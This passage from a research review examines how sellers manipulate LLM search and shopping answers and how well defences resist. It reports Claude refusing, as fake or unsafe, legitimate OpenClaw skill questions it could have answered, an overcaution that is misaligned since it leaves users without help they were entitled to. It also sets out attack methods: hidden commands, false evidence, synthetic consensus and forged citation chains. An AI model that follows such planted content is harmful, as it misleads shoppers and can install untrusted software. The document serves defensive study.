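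Honest competitors can lose as well. When the made-up books competed with three real ones, each book was less likely to be recommended if three pages carried injections than if only one did.

### When everyone rewrites honestly

The race is milder when sellers rewrite their pages without hidden commands or false claims. Puerto and colleagues applied the two methods that had worked best in their benchmark to between one and ten of ten competing pages. One method rewrites the whole text, and the other puts a summary for the model at the top. The more pages used a method, the less each of them gained, and when all ten used it, the average gain was close to zero.

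A list has only one first place, so sellers can't all move up at once. Puerto and colleagues call this a zero-sum game and contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues describe. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because rewriting product descriptions costs money. If ten sellers all pay for it and end up with the same rankings, all ten are slightly worse off. Shoppers may still benefit if the new descriptions are clearer and true.

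Even when rewriting no longer improves a seller's rank, the seller could drop several places by being the only one that doesn't rewrite. Puerto and colleagues compare each adopter's rank with its rank before anyone had rewritten anything. A seller deciding whether to rewrite needs to compare its rank if it does with its rank if it is the only one that doesn't. However, their other results suggest that most rewriting styles make so little difference that a seller could ignore them.

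### When the same sellers meet again

Sellers compete for the same queries week after week, which might give them a reason to hold back. In *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, Hu (2025) models two identical sellers who share a market worth 1 per period. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the answers become less trustworthy and the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value. One seller's average profit in a single period is then:

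| | Rival stays honest | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller stays honest** | 1/2 | (1 − *p*)/2 |
| **Seller attacks** | 1/2 + *p*/2 − *c* | 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* |

Suppose that an attack works half the time, costs 0.05, and leaves 40 percent of the market when both sellers succeed (β = 0.4). Two honest sellers get 0.50 each. A lone attacker gets 0.70 and leaves the rival 0.25, while two attackers get 0.375 each. Both conditions of the dilemma hold. But the second holds because Hu's model assumes that β is below 1, citing Nestaas and colleagues, so the model can't confirm that manipulation damages the market.

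In the repeated game, each seller stays honest until the other attacks, and from then on both attack forever. Let δ be how much a seller values next period's profit relative to today's. Restraint is worthwhile if

δ ≥ (*p* − 2*c*) / (*p* + (1 − β)*p*²)

Sellers are therefore more likely to hold back if they are more patient or face a higher cost. A higher *p* can also encourage restraint, because two sellers who attack each other do more damage when their attacks work, so both have more reason to avoid it. In the example, the threshold is 0.62, but it would be 0.58 if attacks worked 90 percent of the time. Sellers with a δ of 0.6 would stay honest at that success rate but start attacking if a new filter cut it to 50 percent. The filter would have to cut it below about 38 percent to make them hold back again.

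Hu also describes "futile" defences. Attackers who can choose how strong an attack to build may prefer a moderate one even without a defence. In the example, the most profitable success rate is about 56 percent, so a filter that capped the rate at 60 percent would change nothing.

I would be a mistake to read these percentages as forecasts.

They come from made-up inputs. The threat that deters sellers from attacking also works only if each can see when the other attacks. Hu assumes they can, and acknowledges that restraint would be harder to sustain otherwise. But about 87 percent of the injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* were invisible to human visitors, and a seller whose product disappears from an answer can't easily tell whether a rival attacked or the model changed.

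The model is more useful on cost. Hu roughly estimates the price of an attack from the 15 to 450 dollars that Pfrommer and colleagues spent running models in their experiments, which is very little for a query that brings in thousands. Adding a "Summarize with AI" button costs even less. If *c* is zero, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + (1 − β)*p*), which approaches 1 as *p* falls. A free attack is therefore worth trying even if it hardly ever works, unless the seller is extremely patient. That may be why companies use hidden prompts that most models ignore. It also suggests that a defence that only lowers the success rate will not stop sellers from trying, but a penalty for the attempt might.

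## How well do current models, filters and platform rules resist?

Hidden commands cost a seller almost nothing but now rarely work on recent models, while false evidence often does. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in SearchGEO, a test of 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer software, such as which password manager to choose.

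Each model could search the web before answering. The test software returned real Google results but replaced the top result or the top three with pages promoting an invented brand. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that brand. No model recommended the brand without the attack pages.

| What the attacker planted | Average success, 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
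| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| False search snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page with forged authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Forged authority with a citation chain | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Synthetic consensus used a review, a forum thread and a news article that praised the brand without mentioning one another. The citation chain used a page that looked like an institution's study and praised the brand, a review that cited that page, and a forum post that cited both.

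The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 percent on Gemini 3 Flash. Price is a poor guide to protection, because the small GPT-5.4 mini (0.8 percent) resisted attacks far better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.2 percent). Still, Chen and colleagues warn that users of cheaper models may unknowingly get less protection, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5 percent) fits that pattern.

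These rates assume that the attack pages have already reached the top results. The subject also matters. The citation chain worked in 66 percent of attempts for consumer software, the subject closest to shopping, but in only 18 percent for finance.

### Why resisting commands is not enough

In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit commands were the most effective attack on search engines. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training now helps models recognize and refuse such commands. Commands to a model stand out on a product page because they have no legitimate purpose there.

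False evidence contains no instructions, and it is the kind of information a shopper wants the model to find, such as a claim that three testers found a vacuum to be the quietest. A model that ignored all such claims couldn't recommend anything. With Gemini 3 Flash, hidden evidence worked eight times as often as hidden instructions in the same places on the same pages.

False evidence was more convincing when it came from more sources. On Gemini 3 Flash, synthetic consensus succeeded 39 percent of the time with one page, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Repeating a single forged-authority page had almost no effect, and moving the attack pages lower in the ten results made no significant difference. Once a seller's page is in the results, adding a second fake reviewer may therefore help the seller more than ranking higher.

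*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports a similar increase for Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes long reports. The tool adopted a false conclusion 27 percent of the time when given one misleading document and 54 percent when given three. A fourth and fifth document made little difference. The researchers supplied the documents directly, and the conclusions were not about products.

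### The cost of rejecting too much

The two most resistant models in SearchGEO seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other results. GPT-5.4 mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suspect that it relied on its training data. Relying on training data works well against an invented password manager, but it could also exclude an honest new company.

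Both models did badly in a second test, about "skills" (add-ons) for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Following a recommendation for a skill means installing software. Even with no attack, Claude gave no useful answer to any of the ten questions, and in eight cases it rejected OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten sensibly. But when three planted pages praised a made-up skill, GPT-5.4 mini gave the command to install it all ten times. Claude never did.

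GPT-5.4 mini failed every time here, although it resisted 262 of 264 attacks in the main test. It may have had too little information about OpenClaw skills to reject the pages, in which case any new kind of product could cause the same problem. The larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16 of 18 made-up skills in a version of the test that covered three agent systems. Claude's false rejections may be a narrower problem, since it made none in 11 checks on another agent and on ordinary developer tools.

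The models in SearchGEO date from May 2026 or earlier. More recently, *AI Shoppers Bought An Obviously Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reported on 6,156 shopping runs with nine models, of which only Claude Opus never bought the fake deal. This again suggests that models differ widely, although spotting a scam is a different task from choosing between real vacuums.

### Warning the model

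A developer can add a warning to the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues tested one based on advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In it, they ranked types of source by reliability, told the model to treat all web content as potentially hostile, and required two or three independent sources for a claim. With the warning, the attack success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent on DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent on MiniMax M2.7. The rule about independent sources is vulnerable to synthetic consensus, which is designed to satisfy it.

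*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested another warning, which backfired. It told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources support. Across 12 models, the share of cases in which planted content fooled the model rose by 10.5 percentage points. The increase on closed-source models ranged from 2 to 44 points. The prompts and tests differ too much to say why one warning helped and the other hurt, but developers can't assume that a sensible warning will work.

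The software around a model can matter just as much. When Chen and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash inside OpenClaw with nearly default settings, the success of forged authority rose by 31.8 points, but it fell by 9 to 11 points on the other two models.

### Filtering the listings

A platform can also screen sellers' text before the model reads it. Nimase and colleagues tried three filters on the attacks in GEO-BENCH:

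- **Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model. The strategic text sequences made descriptions about nine times as surprising, so this filter catches them easily. Fluent persuasion passes, because it was more predictable than the sellers' original text.
- **A keyword list** flags 78 promotional words and phrases, such as "top choice".
- **An LLM judge** estimates how likely it is that a seller wrote part of a description to sway the ranking and not to help shoppers.

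The keyword list flagged 6 percent of the original descriptions, so Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to match that false-positive rate. They then tested the judge on methods including "Content Improvement", which combines several rewriting styles and had a normalized rank gain of 0.125.

The judge scores a random rewrite above a random original 91 percent of the time, which is very good by one common measure, but at the chosen threshold it flags only 31 percent of the rewrites. The filter replaces each flagged rewrite with the original text, which reduces that rewrite's gain to zero. If the flagged rewrites had been typical, the average gain would have fallen by 31 percent, to 0.086. It fell only to 0.108 because the judge mostly caught rewrites that had not helped the seller.

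The judge also produces many false positives. If 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 listings were rewrites of this kind, it would flag 31 of them, along with 594 of the 9,900 honest ones.

The keyword list did much better on these rewrites, cutting their gain to 0.015. The judge did better on rewrites that added statistics, cutting their gain from 0.090 to 0.021, while the keyword list cut it only to 0.071. Using both filters catches more, but it flags 10 percent of honest descriptions, and one version of tree search still kept 0.081 of its 0.177 gain. Thresholds also transfer badly between datasets. Nimase and colleagues set one for a 5 percent false-positive rate on four datasets, and it flagged 43 percent of the originals in the fifth.

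None of the attackers tried to evade the judge, so a real seller who did might be flagged less often. If honest sellers improve their pages, the judge might flag them more often than the 6 percent suggests, because it flagged 74 percent of the rewrites with added statistics. For example, it might flag a vacuum maker's page for adding correct noise measurements.

### Looking for persuasion

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, gave an LLM judge a narrower task. It scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five kinds of persuasion: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, comparisons that run down competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. If *m* is the highest of the five scores and is at least 0.65, the listing's overall score is:

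score = max(weighted average of the five, 0.5 + 0.6 × (*m* − 0.65))

If *m* is lower, only the weighted average counts. Listings that score 0.55 or more go to the bottom of the ranking. The judge scores in steps of 0.1, so one very strong device usually decides the outcome. An *m* of 0.8 gives a listing score of 0.59, which leads to demotion, while an *m* of 0.7 gives 0.53, which does not. The platform can therefore tell the seller which kind of persuasion caused the demotion, and the seller can appeal. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and for text that exaggerates its relevance to the query.

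Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 attacks that a model had revised for up to five rounds to try to rank a product first. One attack, a fake review whose author claimed to have tried several brands and seen the rivals fail, moved a car hose from tenth place to first. SCI-Defense detected 90 percent of the attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96 percent of those written as reviews, with a false-positive rate of 1.2 percent. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted a product into the top three.

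This success is partly due to the attacks being conspicuously long. A filter that flagged every listing longer than 3,437 characters caught 87 and 80 percent of them, with about the same false-positive rate. Yu and colleagues showed that their judge can still tell attacks from honest listings of the same length, so it doesn't rely on length alone. Shortening the attacks made them much weaker, but most of those that still worked got past the filter.

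The judge does not check whether claims are true. It caught only 3 percent of rewrites with added statistics, and 1 percent of texts that listed every conceivable user and use of a product. A false noise figure for the vacuum would probably pass. The same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the listings, which may have made detection easier. One of the researchers is affiliated with TopCited.ai, which already uses SCI-Defense.

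### Demoting rewritten pages

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence called GEO Defender, built using examples of rewritten pages. It first reorders the search results with a small model trained to rank an original page above a version rewritten by a GEO method. It then gives the model that writes the answer a list of lessons about which sources to trust. Another model compiled these lessons from earlier successes and failures.

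In the tests, one page in ten had been rewritten. Without a defence, five models used that page as a source 50.3 percent of the time on average. With GEO Defender, the rate was 6.2 percent overall, 5.0 percent for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. A perplexity filter had almost no effect, and a fixed warning reduced the rate only to 47.0 percent. GEO Defender also worked on four rewriting methods that were not among its examples.

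It is less clear that a search engine should want this. The rewritten pages kept the facts of the originals, and Li and colleagues write that optimization and manipulation differ in intent, not mechanism. Their defence can't detect intent, so the vacuum maker who replaced "whisper-quiet technology" with correct measurements might disappear from the answers along with the sellers who lied. Answers in the study kept using the other, unmodified pages, but that doesn't help an honest seller who has rewritten one.

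### Checking sources against one another

A page can't prove its own claims, but a search engine could compare it with other pages. One existing defence splits the search results into groups, has a model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. Nestaas and colleagues expect this to work for simple facts, such as who the US president is, because most pages agree and one false page wouldn't change the combined answer.

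They doubt that a vote among sources would work for choosing between products, because honest sources disagree. Ten manufacturers' pages may recommend ten different vacuums, and two planted reviews for the same product would then win the vote. Even independent testers may disagree, because one cares about noise and another about price. A vote might still settle factual questions, such as how loud each vacuum is, if several laboratories have measured it.

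Asking several models doesn't help if they all read the same pages. In a test reported in *TriShieldRAG* (2026) where all the retrieved text was false, models from three companies had an agreement score of 0.96 and were wrong 99 percent of the time.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* had more success with two "consensus" filters, which removed the invented brand in 95 and 90 percent of cases. However, they might also remove a real brand that is new or little known.

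Another approach is attribution, or tracing a recommendation back to the text that caused it. A shopper could then see that the model recommended a camera because its maker claimed to be "funding world peace". Nestaas and colleagues, who give this example, point out that no reliable method exists yet, that many users wouldn't check, and that attackers could use the explanations to learn what influences the model. The links in current answers can't replace attribution, because Bing usually didn't mention the page behind a successful external attack.

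With attribution, a shopper would also see three favourable reviews without learning that one company wrote them all. Chen and colleagues therefore propose checking where claims come from, whether sources are independent, and whether citations lead back to real evidence. This targets synthetic consensus directly, but they did not test it. The checks could also be expensive, because the engine has to investigate the sources for every query, while the attacker needs only a few cheap pages.

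### What the platforms forbid

Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about their attacks in March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and changed Bing to reduce it. The paper does not describe the changes or report repeating the experiments on the updated system, so it can't show how much the changes helped.

In May 2026, Google extended the definition of spam in its search policies, as Schwartz reports in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The old definition covered deceiving users and manipulating search systems to rank content highly. The new one also covers manipulating them to get content featured prominently, and gives "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as an example.

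Google doesn't define what counts as manipulating a response, and none of the specific practices it lists is unique to AI answers. Some of its rules still clearly apply. The rule against hidden text includes white text on a white background, so the vacuum page with the secret message breaks it. Rules against spammy forum posts and networks of near-identical sites may cover some synthetic consensus. It's less clear whether any rule covers the false claim that the vacuum is the quietest. The rule on scams mentions false information about a business or service, but Google doesn't say whether an exaggerated product claim would break it.

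Google may rank a site lower or remove it from the results if automated systems or human reviewers find that it breaks the rules. The penalty will deter sellers only if they think Google is likely to catch them, and the policy includes no figure for how often Google catches manipulation of AI answers.

Penalties are also hard to target when the manipulative text is on someone else's site. If Google punishes only that site, the seller who benefits loses little. But companies could plant such text to get a rival banned if Google punishes the seller. A search policy also doesn't cover the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons.
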